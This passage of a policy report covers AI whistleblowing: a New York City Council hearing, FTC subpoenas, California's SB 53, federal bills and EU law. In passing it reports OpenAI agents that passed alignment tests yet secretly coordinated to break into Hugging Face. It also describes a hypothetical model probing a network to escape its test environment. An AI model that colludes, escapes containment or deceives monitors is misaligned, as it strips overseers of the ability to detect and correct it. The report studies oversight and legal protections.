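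The council's hearing was its first since 2022 to include all 51 members. It lasted ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*. Coxon came voluntarily, but Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, came under subpoena, a legal order to testify, which the council rarely uses (Gioino 2026, *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*). A subpoena can help a witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because these agreements commonly make an exception for testimony required by law.

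Coxon told the council that humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that this could end in human extinction. His most useful testimony was the more modest claim that AI now writes most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". Legislators could test that claim by asking each company what share of AI-written changes a person reviews, and how often reviewers reject one. A competitor would learn very little from the answers about how to build a model.

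Kokotajlo argued that companies might not notice when their safety work had failed. He said the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had earned "reasonable-looking scores" on alignment tests, yet they had coordinated in secret and OpenAI had taken days to find out. He said the field was more like psychology than engineering, because developers train AI systems instead of designing them part by part.

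Turner gave the only detailed account of an attempt to change a company from inside. He had opposed a contract between Google and the Pentagon that he said did not restrict "killer robots or mass spying". According to Gioino, Turner sent Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, who Turner said had not finished evaluating them when Google signed. Turner left in June. His complaint was about how customers might use AI, but his experience resembles that of Robbie Miller at Uber, where managers also promised a review that they did not finish in time.

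Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three, somewhat lower than Coxon's estimate for loss of control, which is not quite the same event. Neither man can base his figure on a record of past cases. The witnesses were also not fully independent, since they had worked in the same small industry and followed the same incidents. For both reasons, their estimates are much weaker evidence than two separate tests would be.

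### What the companies told the council

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to attend the hearing after the office of Julie Menin, the council's speaker, warned that they could face subpoenas, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Meta had already agreed. Unlike a newspaper, which can only ask a company for comment, the council could put executives in the same room as their critics.

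Menin asked each of the four companies to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe, but none could, according to *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026). Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, answered, "I don't know", and did not think it mattered whether the figure was 1%, 10% or 20%. That answer is reasonable for deciding whether to take precautions at all, but poor for deciding which ones to take. In the first section's example, an inquiry alone was worth its cost above 1%, but an inquiry with an expensive delay was worth it only above 20%.

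Jumaane Williams, New York City's elected Public Advocate, asked which guardrail AI companies would resist most, and why. His office's press release, *NYC PUBLIC ADVOCATE QUESTIONS A.I. INDUSTRY LEADERS ABOUT DANGERS AND SAFEGUARDS* (2026), suggests that lawmakers should aim for the level of protection the companies name in answer. Executives can answer his question without predicting the future, but the measure a company most dislikes may just be badly designed.

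The council was considering a package of bills. One, from Menin, would give whistleblowers who report violations by AI companies a share of the fines the city recovers. Coxon would have received nothing under it, because he described no violation. Another bill would require outside validation of some AI systems before anyone deploys them in the city. That would address Kokotajlo's concern only if the outside evaluators had better tests than the ones OpenAI used, which its agents had passed.

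Menin also encouraged current and former staff to give the council information "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). A confidential conversation would suit an employee who has documents but wants to keep her job. The council's power is limited, though, because federal and state governments do most AI regulation. According to WGAU, President Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax" and in late September signed an agreement that relied on voluntary steps by the companies.

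### David Robinson's argument against trial and error

Robinson argued that OpenAI's trial-and-error approach to safety guarantees periodic failures, and compared AI with nuclear plants. To get a licence to run a reactor, an American company has to analyse how the plant would behave in accidents that may never have happened. A developer that works by trial and error learns about some accidents only when they occur.

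Whether failures are guaranteed depends on how fast the company learns. Suppose every release has a 3% chance of a serious failure that testing misses. The chance of at least one failure is then 46% after 20 releases and 78% after 50. But if the company learns enough from each release to halve the risk of the next, the total chance never exceeds about 6%, however many models it releases. Robinson's conclusion holds if new abilities create dangers about as fast as the company removes old ones. Events in the summer of 2026 gave his conclusion some support, since OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before its agents reached Hugging Face.

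OpenAI has long defended gradual release, which it calls iterative deployment. It argues that laboratory tests cannot anticipate everything people will do with a model, so releasing weaker models first lets the company and the public learn while mistakes are still small. Altman has also said that AI's benefits warrant accepting some risks, according to a headline in The Straits Times. This argument is strong for products whose failures are limited and reversible, but much weaker for a failure that nobody could undo. It also hardly covers tests inside the company, where the Hugging Face incident began.

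The nuclear comparison has limits too. Nuclear regulators have also learned from accidents, as when they tightened American rules after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Engineers can also calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from known physics, but if Kokotajlo is right that AI is closer to psychology, nobody can yet do the same for a frontier model. A regulator that demanded such an analysis would have to halt development or accept weak calculations, which can be as misleading as AECL's figure of four in a billion for the Therac-25.

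Robinson had an unusual advantage as a critic because the launch reports he worked on in his old job are public. He could discuss OpenAI's methods without revealing a secret, and readers could check his argument against the reports. A sceptic might ask why he helped to produce them if he thought the approach was bound to fail. He may have seen the pattern of failures only after several launches, but his argument does not depend on when he noticed it.

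### Why a specific warning is easier to act on

Robinson and Coxon had both resigned, so their companies could no longer dismiss them but could still have sued them for breaking confidentiality. Whistleblower laws generally protect reports to an authority more than magazine essays or posts on X, and Coxon's later testimony could not change the legal position of his earlier posts. Both men lowered the risk of a lawsuit by keeping their warnings general, because an argument about a company's whole approach can rest on public facts and opinion.

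A company can agree with a general warning and change nothing, as Anthropic nearly did in its response to Coxon. Its response to questions about particular incidents gave legislators much more useful information. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress noted that, by Anthropic's account, its earliest incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. The company began reviewing its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The legislators concluded that nothing in Anthropic's answer suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

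That criticism is specific enough that Anthropic could refute it by showing that a monitor was about to flag the April incident, or fix the problem by reviewing test records every week. The statement that humanity will probably lose control of AI is too general to refute or act on in this way. General warnings are better suited to changing laws, because legislators deciding whether companies should need permission to train a model have to consider dangers that have not yet happened. Such warnings can also create enough public pressure for officials to ask the specific questions.

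### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In mid-October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Shane Jones had written to about Microsoft's image generator, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

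The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive business practices, which lets it ask whether a company misled customers about its safeguards or exposed them to harm they could not reasonably avoid. That power is poorly suited to Coxon's main claim, because a company that openly admits its technology might be catastrophic is not obviously deceiving anyone about it.

The FTC reportedly issued the subpoenas because of the safety incidents, not a tip from staff. Both companies had disclosed the incidents, so the agency did not need an insider to learn about them. Its inquiry began in the summer, so Coxon's resignation in September probably came too late to prompt it. An employee may still have contributed to the inquiry privately.

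Former staff could help the inquiry even if none of them started it, because they know which documents exist. Someone who had worked on launch reports, as Robinson did, could tell investigators which test results the writers had seen before publication. If a report called a safeguard effective when the company's own tests had shown otherwise, the FTC could compare that claim with the test records.

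## American law: California's statute and the federal bills

Before giving the Federal Trade Commission such test records, a current employee would need to know whether her employer could dismiss her for it. No single federal whistleblower law settles this. Congress has written these protections one sector at a time, for example for nuclear workers in 1978 and federal employees in 1989, according to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. An employee of an AI company therefore has to find an existing law that covers her report.

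The 1989 law has the most suitable wording, because it uses the "substantial and specific danger" standard. But Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that it covers only government employees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron scandal, protects staff of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud. An engineer could use it to report that her company had told investors its tests were secure when it knew they weren't, but not to report only that the tests were insecure.

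A 2013 law protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It may protect staff at an AI company that works for the government, though a court might have to decide whether it covers dangers unrelated to the contract. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to protect contractors' staff from retaliation ordered by a federal employee, according to congress.wiki's *Record* (2026).

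State laws fill part of the gap. California's Labor Code protects employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law, either inside the company or to a public agency, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law also protects an employee who reasonably believes that her employer's conduct poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She normally has to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as when the danger is imminent and serious. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, names section 740 as a possible basis for lawsuits by people dismissed after raising concerns about AI safeguards.

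Illinois, like New York, protects good-faith reports of such dangers, as LawAI notes, although Sayidali and colleagues treat New York as the only exception among the states. The general rule in California, where many of the largest AI companies are, does not protect these reports.

### Who and what California's new law covers

California added a narrower protection for reports of danger in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets several conditions a warning must meet to be protected.

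The law applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The special protection covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These include a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. A researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour would qualify, but Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have. The definition does not mention contractors or former employees.

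A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but only if it results from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
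- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The threshold depends on the size of the harm, not the average loss. A 1% chance of a $2 billion disaster and a certain loss of $20 million cost the same on average, but only the disaster is large enough to count. The Therac-25's six overdoses and Uber's fatal crash would both have fallen far below the threshold.

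The employee may also report that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules, with no threshold of harm to meet. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and they must not make materially false statements about their compliance. An employee who finds the company skipping a test it promised in its framework can report the omission without estimating casualties. However, a company can reduce its exposure by promising less. LawAI made a similar objection in 2025, when it argued that protecting only reports of company policy breaches would discourage companies from adopting strong policies.

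### Where the employee can report, and what she can recover

SB 53 protects reports to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include newspapers or private evaluators such as METR, so Tomek Korbak's contact with METR would not by itself have been a protected report. The law also bans agreements that block protected reports. *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), a Bloomberg Government article by two lawyers at a firm that advises whistleblowers, describes this ban too broadly when it says the law stops companies from using confidentiality agreements to prevent staff from speaking publicly.

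Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger or violation to use it, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The company must send her monthly updates and, at least once a quarter, share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, leaving out anyone the report accuses. BART's engineers had to approach a director in secret to get attention at that level. But quarterly sharing may be too slow if the company plans to release the model next month.

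An employee can sue if the company retaliates against her for reporting. She has to show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the company's action would deter other employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the judge's order.

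The statute lets courts award legal fees to an employee who wins, but it does not expressly provide compensation for lost pay or distress. The Bloomberg Government article criticises this omission and contrasts the statute with other California whistleblower laws. The employee can still use those laws if her report falls under them. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for each breach of the transparency rules, but SB 53 sets no fine for breaking its whistleblower rules.

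Official figures on how employees use the law are not due until 2027. From 1 January that year, the Attorney General must produce an annual report with anonymised totals of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services must do the same for critical safety incidents. The employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law. The totals will be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that there were few dangers, that few employees qualified or that many were afraid to report.

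### The federal proposals

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, at almost any employer, who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure "to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect them if they report a security lapse that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, which was the subject of Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo at OpenAI.

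The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors and colleagues with the power to act. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor, and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages, including her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or first force her into arbitration, which usually keeps a dispute out of public view.

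The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* recorded no further action by June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They praise the amendment for covering contractors, though the 2025 bill already covers them.

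The Senate's version of the defence bill reached the chamber's calendar on 15 June, according to Bill Sponsor's *S. 4784* (2026). Other AI measures have competed for a place in it, including one that Gold (2026) describes in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The whistleblower amendment can become law only if it is in the text that both chambers pass, and Congress often finishes the defence bill in December.

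Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 for comment before formally introducing a bill (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reports that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass out of committee or the House.

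The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) copies the Senate bill's rules on contractors, double back pay and arbitration. It leaves out security lapses and defines an AI violation as a breach of federal law. It appears to cover reports of danger only through a cross-reference to the law for government employees. A court could read that reference as giving private staff the same protection, but someone deciding whether to report a danger would have to rely on a court reading it that way.

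The draft would also stop states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says that the draft would "federalize" SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would share in enforcing the national standard. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objects that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

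Under the federal draft, California's employees would gain double back pay, and contractors would gain protection. But the draft's whistleblower section doesn't require an anonymous channel, monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors. If the federal law displaced California's requirements for these, employees would lose the part of SB 53 that can help before anyone retaliates.

### One warning under each law

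Sayidali and colleagues suggest a test case based on the Hugging Face break-in. Suppose an engineer at a large frontier developer sees a model probe the network for a way out of its test environment. She tells her manager, who promises to look into it. A week later, with the release approaching, she warns a government agency that the model may break out. She thinks a breakout could cost other companies $50 million.

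Under SB 53, her job qualifies, and so does the type of incident, because the model would be evading its developer's control. But a $50 million loss is only 5% of the damage threshold, so she would need good grounds to think that a much larger loss was possible or that the company had broken its published framework.

The Senate bill has no damage threshold, but she would have to show that she reasonably believed the danger was substantial and specific. That would be easier if the model could reach a hospital's computers than if it could reach only a website. The manager's promise would also make her case harder, because the bill covers a failure to respond appropriately to a danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that an employer could cite any response, even a cosmetic one, and they want Congress to delete the phrase. Robbie Miller would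 have had the same problem at Uber, where his superior had promised a review. An employee who went to the government on the day she found the fault might be even worse off, because the company would have had no time to respond.

| Law or proposal | Would it protect her warning? | Main remedies | Status or latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing federal laws | Uncertain, but possibly if the company is a federal contractor or misled investors | Vary by law | In force |
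| New York's Section 740, if she works there | Probably, if her belief is reasonable, since she told her manager first | Reinstatement and lost pay | In force |
| California's general rule | Only if she reports a breach of law | Compensation | In force |
| SB 53 | Only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the harm could exceed the threshold or that the company broke the transparency rules | Temporary court orders and legal fees | In force since January 2026 |
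| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Probably, if she reasonably believes the company failed to respond appropriately | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | In committee in June 2026 |
| Defence bill amendment | Nearly the same as the Act | Nearly the same as the Act | Introduced in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Possibly, through the cross-reference, or if she reports a breach of federal law | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages | Discussion draft in June 2026 |

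All of these laws would leave her exposed if she took the same warning to a newspaper instead.

### Agreements that discourage people from reporting

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal bills but argue that they do too little for people who, unlike the engineer in the example, are still deciding whether to speak. The bills would stop a company from using a non-disclosure agreement to override a whistleblower's rights, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in March 2026 that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know this.

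Financial regulation offers a model. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)'s Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act against a company for imposing such an agreement even if the agreement never stopped anyone from reporting. It brought a record number of these cases in the 2024 financial year, including one that led to an $18 million penalty.

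Gitau and colleagues propose a similar ban for AI, covering any agreement that employees could reasonably understand as restricting a protected report. Companies could comply easily by stating in every contract that staff may report to the authorities without permission. SB 53 already does part of this. It forbids developers to make contracts that block protected reports, and requires them to tell covered employees about their rights by displaying a notice or writing to them every year. But an employee who hasn't reported anything has little reason to sue over a contract, so the ban may have little effect unless an official enforces it.

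The SEC's recent record shows that even a strong rule depends on the agency that enforces it. Debevoise reports that the SEC has given these cases less emphasis under the current administration. Gitau and colleagues want the Department of Labor to be able to fine companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation of the Act, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. A future administration could neglect this power too.

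### Testers whom the company does not pay

Outsiders do much of the testing of frontier models. They include independent evaluators, academics and "red-teamers", who deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The federal bills protect only people whom the employer pays. An evaluator often works under an unpaid partnership between her organisation and the developer, as Gitau and colleagues explain, so she is neither the developer's employee nor its contractor. If she told a regulator that the developer had shown it only the favourable results of her tests, the Senate bill would not stop the developer from ending her access.

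Adding her to the list of protected people would not be enough, because an unpaid tester would get no money from an award of twice her lost pay. Her main risks are that the developer will suspend her account or sue her for breaking its terms of service. She would need a court that could restore her access or block the lawsuit.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act shows why the definition matters. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower complaints under that law, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary of a public company. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court later ruled that it also covered the staff of a public company's contractors. To avoid a similar dispute over AI, Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. That would include many professional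 evaluators, but not a volunteer who tests the public version of a chatbot.

Outside evaluators also need to know whom to tell. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that they report first to a senior safety employee, then to an oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to the government. A law could protect them at each step. It could also stop the developer from withdrawing their access while a report is under review, unless they had breached security. Evaluators would then know before any dispute when they could take a report to the next step.

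The Great American AI Act contains part of such a system for the private auditors it would license. If a developer broke the audit rules in a way that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the auditor would have to refer the breach to the US Attorney General within seven days. California gives developers only 24 hours to report an imminent danger.

### Shares and visas

Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $1.7 million in vested equity when he refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. None of the federal bills mentions equity. They forbid discrimination in the terms of "employment or post-employment", and a court might apply that ban to a company that cancelled a former employee's shares. But Sayidali and colleagues warn that a court might treat the value of shares in a private company as too speculative.

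Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If an engineer lost a year's pay at that level, double back pay would be about $1.1 million with equity included, or about $480,000 to $620,000 without it.

Sayidali and colleagues want the law to name the cancellation of equity as a form of retaliation, and Gitau and colleagues want back pay to include equity. Congress would need to do both, because cancellation takes away shares an employee has already earned, while back pay replaces what she would have earned if she had kept her job. Neither change clearly covers OpenAI's other threat, to exclude former staff from the sales where they could sell their units.

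Employees on work visas have another reason to stay silent, because if they lose their job they may also lose the right to remain in the United States. Reinstatement after a long case would be of little use to someone who had already had to leave. Gitau and colleagues propose letting an employee on a visa stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending, if she can credibly show that retaliation has put her status at risk.

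### The case against wider protection

Employers can fairly object that the federal bills cover far more than dangerous frontier models. The Senate bill defines AI to include systems that learn from data, except common products such as word processors, and sets no minimum size for an employer. A program that plans hospital shifts could count as AI under this definition. California avoided this breadth with what an Assembly analysis called a "very light-touch" approach, but its law leaves out most people who work at AI companies.

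The burden of proof can also be unfair to companies. Suppose "clear and convincing" means about 75% certainty, and in each of 100 cases the employee has shown that her report contributed to her dismissal. If the evidence in each makes it 60% likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway, the company loses all 100, including about 60 in which her report did not change the outcome. The main argument for accepting this is that the company has the personnel files and can document its reasons before it dismisses anyone.

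Gitau and colleagues would go further and presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer can show otherwise. This would help people like the OpenAI safety executive whom the company fired within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. It could also make managers hesitate to remove an incompetent safety employee who had just filed a complaint, even though incompetent safety staff are dangerous.

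Many reports will be mistaken, too. Debevoise notes that whistleblowers may have valid concerns but lack the wider context for a company's decisions. Using the illustrative figures in the first section, a law that protected the 160 correct reports would also have to protect 980 mistaken ones, and officials would need enough technical staff to tell the two apart. But the law cannot protect only the people who turn out to be right, because the engineer does not know whether she is right when she decides whether to report.

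These drawbacks are easiest to justify when the engineer reports confidentially to officials. If the engineer is wrong, an investigator loses some time, but the company's secrets can stay confidential. Gitau and colleagues also want to protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They acknowledge that letting employees go directly to the public would be unprecedented in the United States. The objection to protecting public disclosure is stronger because a company can't make a secret confidential again after it is published.

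## European law: must staff report internally first?

Unlike American law, European law already protects some employees who take a warning to the public. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), or the Whistleblower Directive, sets the conditions for this protection. It also lets employees go to a public authority without telling their employer, although the first draft would generally have made them report internally first. Member states must pass their own laws to carry out a directive, so in practice an employee relies on her country's version.

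### Whom the Directive protects, and how

The Directive covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including employees, freelancers, shareholders, directors, trainees and the staff of contractors. It also covers former staff, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives whom an employer might punish in the reporter's place. California's SB 53 covers only employees who handle the risk of critical incidents. The American bills leave out unpaid outside testers, but these testers would probably qualify in Europe, because the Directive also covers breaches at other organisations that the reporter deals with through work.

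A breach is an act or omission that is unlawful under certain EU rules or defeats their purpose. Under the Directive, the reporter must reasonably believe that her information is true and that the Directive covers it. According to the preamble, her motives are irrelevant. A reasonable suspicion is enough, but an unsubstantiated rumour is not. An engineer with a single log file could probably meet this standard if she can connect the log to a rule.

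Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal channel and appoint an impartial person or department to follow up reports. They have seven days to acknowledge a report and then up to three months to give feedback. National authorities have similar deadlines, but in justified cases they can take up to six months to give feedback. Feedback means telling the reporter what the recipient has done or plans to do, and why. A company that is still deciding can meet the deadline by telling the reporter so, which means the law doesn't guarantee that the problem will be fixed by then.

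Recipients of a report must keep the reporter's identity confidential, with exceptions for investigations and court cases. Each country decides whether companies and authorities must accept anonymous reports. A non-disclosure agreement cannot block a report if the employee reasonably believes she needs to disclose the information to reveal a breach, and no contract can waive her rights. OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have stopped a European employee from making such a report, though it might still have restricted her other criticism of the company.

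The Directive also makes retaliation easier to prove. Under SB 53, an employee has to show that her report probably contributed to her punishment, but under the Directive she has to show only that she reported and then suffered some detriment. The court then presumes that the two are connected unless the employer proves that it had duly justified grounds. If her manager refuses her a promotion two months after her report, the employer will need evidence to justify the refusal, such as poor appraisals from before the report.

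Like the 90-day presumption proposed for American law, this could also help an underperforming employee who files a report to protect her job. The Directive requires penalties for knowingly false reports, but they wouldn't apply if her report were true.

The list of forbidden retaliation includes "psychiatric or medical referrals", which the 2018 draft did not mention. Blake Lemoine said Google asked whether he had seen a psychiatrist and suggested he take mental health leave. A European employee who had reported a breach could challenge such a referral.

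### What changed on 2 August 2026

DATUREX's *Reporting of infringements and protection of reporting persons* shows that Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies the Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, held that this protection began only on 2 August 2026. Until then, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), an employee could rely on the Directive only if her report also concerned a subject it already covered, such as product safety or privacy. AIWI disagreed, arguing that the AI Act is itself a product safety law, and the dispute still matters to anyone who reported before August 2026.

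On the same day, the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The office can also demand access to a model where necessary, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

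Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* (2026) explains that the AI Act's rules on labelling deepfakes and other AI-generated content began to apply in August 2026, but an amendment postponed other parts of the Act. An employee who sees her company ignoring a postponed duty may not yet have a breach to report.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office opened its own reporting tool, the *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, in November 2025. It is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the tool also takes reports about organisations that use those systems. Members of the public can use a separate complaints tool.

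An employee can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out her name. A secure inbox lets the office ask her questions while she stays anonymous. This would help an engineer whose log is hard to understand without an explanation. The office aims to confirm receipt within seven working days and to say within 14 whether it is competent to handle the case. It should give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

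The office can investigate suspected breaches of the AI Act, such as prohibited practices or failures by providers of general-purpose models to meet their obligations. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff receive the reports, and the office refers cases outside its remit to national authorities. AIWI, which advised on the tool's policies, says it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026.

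The training company AI CERTs, a weak source, found no published figures on the tool's use as of early 2026. It reports that a similar Commission tool for breaches of the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, received 20 reports in 2024. That tool opened at the end of April, so it averaged two or three reports a month.

### Warnings that European law does not cover

The Directive protects a warning about a danger only if the danger breaks a rule or defeats the rule's purpose. Koivula and Koch, who work for the Future of Life Institute and AIWI, give poor cybersecurity at a provider of a high-risk general-purpose model as an example of a reportable breach. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo on OpenAI's security might therefore qualify if a European employee wrote it today. David Robinson's argument that trial and error guarantees periodic failures probably would not,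 because he names no broken rule.

Koivula and Koch also say it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model. The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report that incident under the AI Act, but that companies might not have to report future ones. If a company has no duty to report an incident, an employee cannot report its silence as a breach.

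Staff outside the EU can report through the AI Office's tool, but they generally lack the Directive's protection unless they have a contract under EU law. This requirement excludes most employees of American frontier developers. An engineer in San Francisco could not rely on SB 53 either, because it does not protect reports to European regulators. AIWI suggests she may have protection under the SEC's whistleblower programme if her information shows that the company misled its shareholders. Otherwise, she depends on the AI Office keeping her identity secret.

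National laws also differ, including in their rules on going public. Every member state had adopted a whistleblower law by July 2025, but a 2024 Commission report found that several needed to cover a wider range of breaches or better protect reporters from retaliation. When Koivula and Koch wrote their guide, Ireland had not yet designated a regulator to receive reports about AI. They expected national authorities to offer reporters the strongest protection, although the AI Office has more expertise in general-purpose models.

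### A report made in Paris on 1 September 2026

Suppose an engineer in Paris has reasonable grounds to believe that her company is breaching the AI Act, and reports it on Tuesday 1 September 2026. The dates below follow the Directive and the AI Office's published deadlines. Some may differ under French law, so she should check with a lawyer or the Défenseur des droits, a public body that supports whistleblowers.

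| Where she reports | Acknowledgement due | Feedback due | When she can go public if nobody takes appropriate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her company only | 8 September | 8 December at the latest | Only after she has also reported to an authority and its deadline has passed |
| A French authority | 8 September | 1 December, or 1 March 2027 in justified cases | After the authority's deadline |
| The AI Office | 10 September, with a decision on competence by 21 September | 1 December, or 1 March 2027 in exceptional cases | Probably after the office's deadline |
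| Her company and a French authority | 8 September from both | The dates above for each | Most safely after both deadlines |

The Directive does not state when an authority's three-month period begins. If it runs from an acknowledgement on 8 September, the authority's deadlines fall a week later than in the table, so she would be wise to wait the extra week.

Her position is less certain if she has used the AI Office's tool. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same terms as those who report to national authorities. But its rule on going public refers to the channels that member states set up, and a court might not treat a report to the AI Office as equivalent. She could avoid the problem by sending the same report to a French authority.

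The first row is the easiest to misread. The Directive requires an external report before a person goes public, with or without an internal one, although Koivula and Koch write that either kind of report is enough. If she waits for her company until 8 December and writes to an authority the next day, the authority's answer is due by 9 March 2027, or by 9 June if it extends the deadline. In total, she could wait more than nine months before she can safely speak to a newspaper.

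She can skip these steps if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public, for example because the damage would be irreversible. If the model were already interfering with a hospital's computers, she could probably go public on 1 September. One unexplained transfer during a test would be much weaker grounds. She can also go public at once if she reasonably believes that an authority is unlikely to address the breach, perhaps because it is involved, or that reporting to it would expose her to retaliation.

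### How the internal-first rule disappeared

In its 2018 proposal, the European Commission wrote that staff "are generally required to use internal channels first". They could go to an authority if the company took no appropriate action within three months. They could also go directly to an authority if, for example, no internal channel was available or using one could undermine an official investigation. Contractors and suppliers did not have to report internally first.

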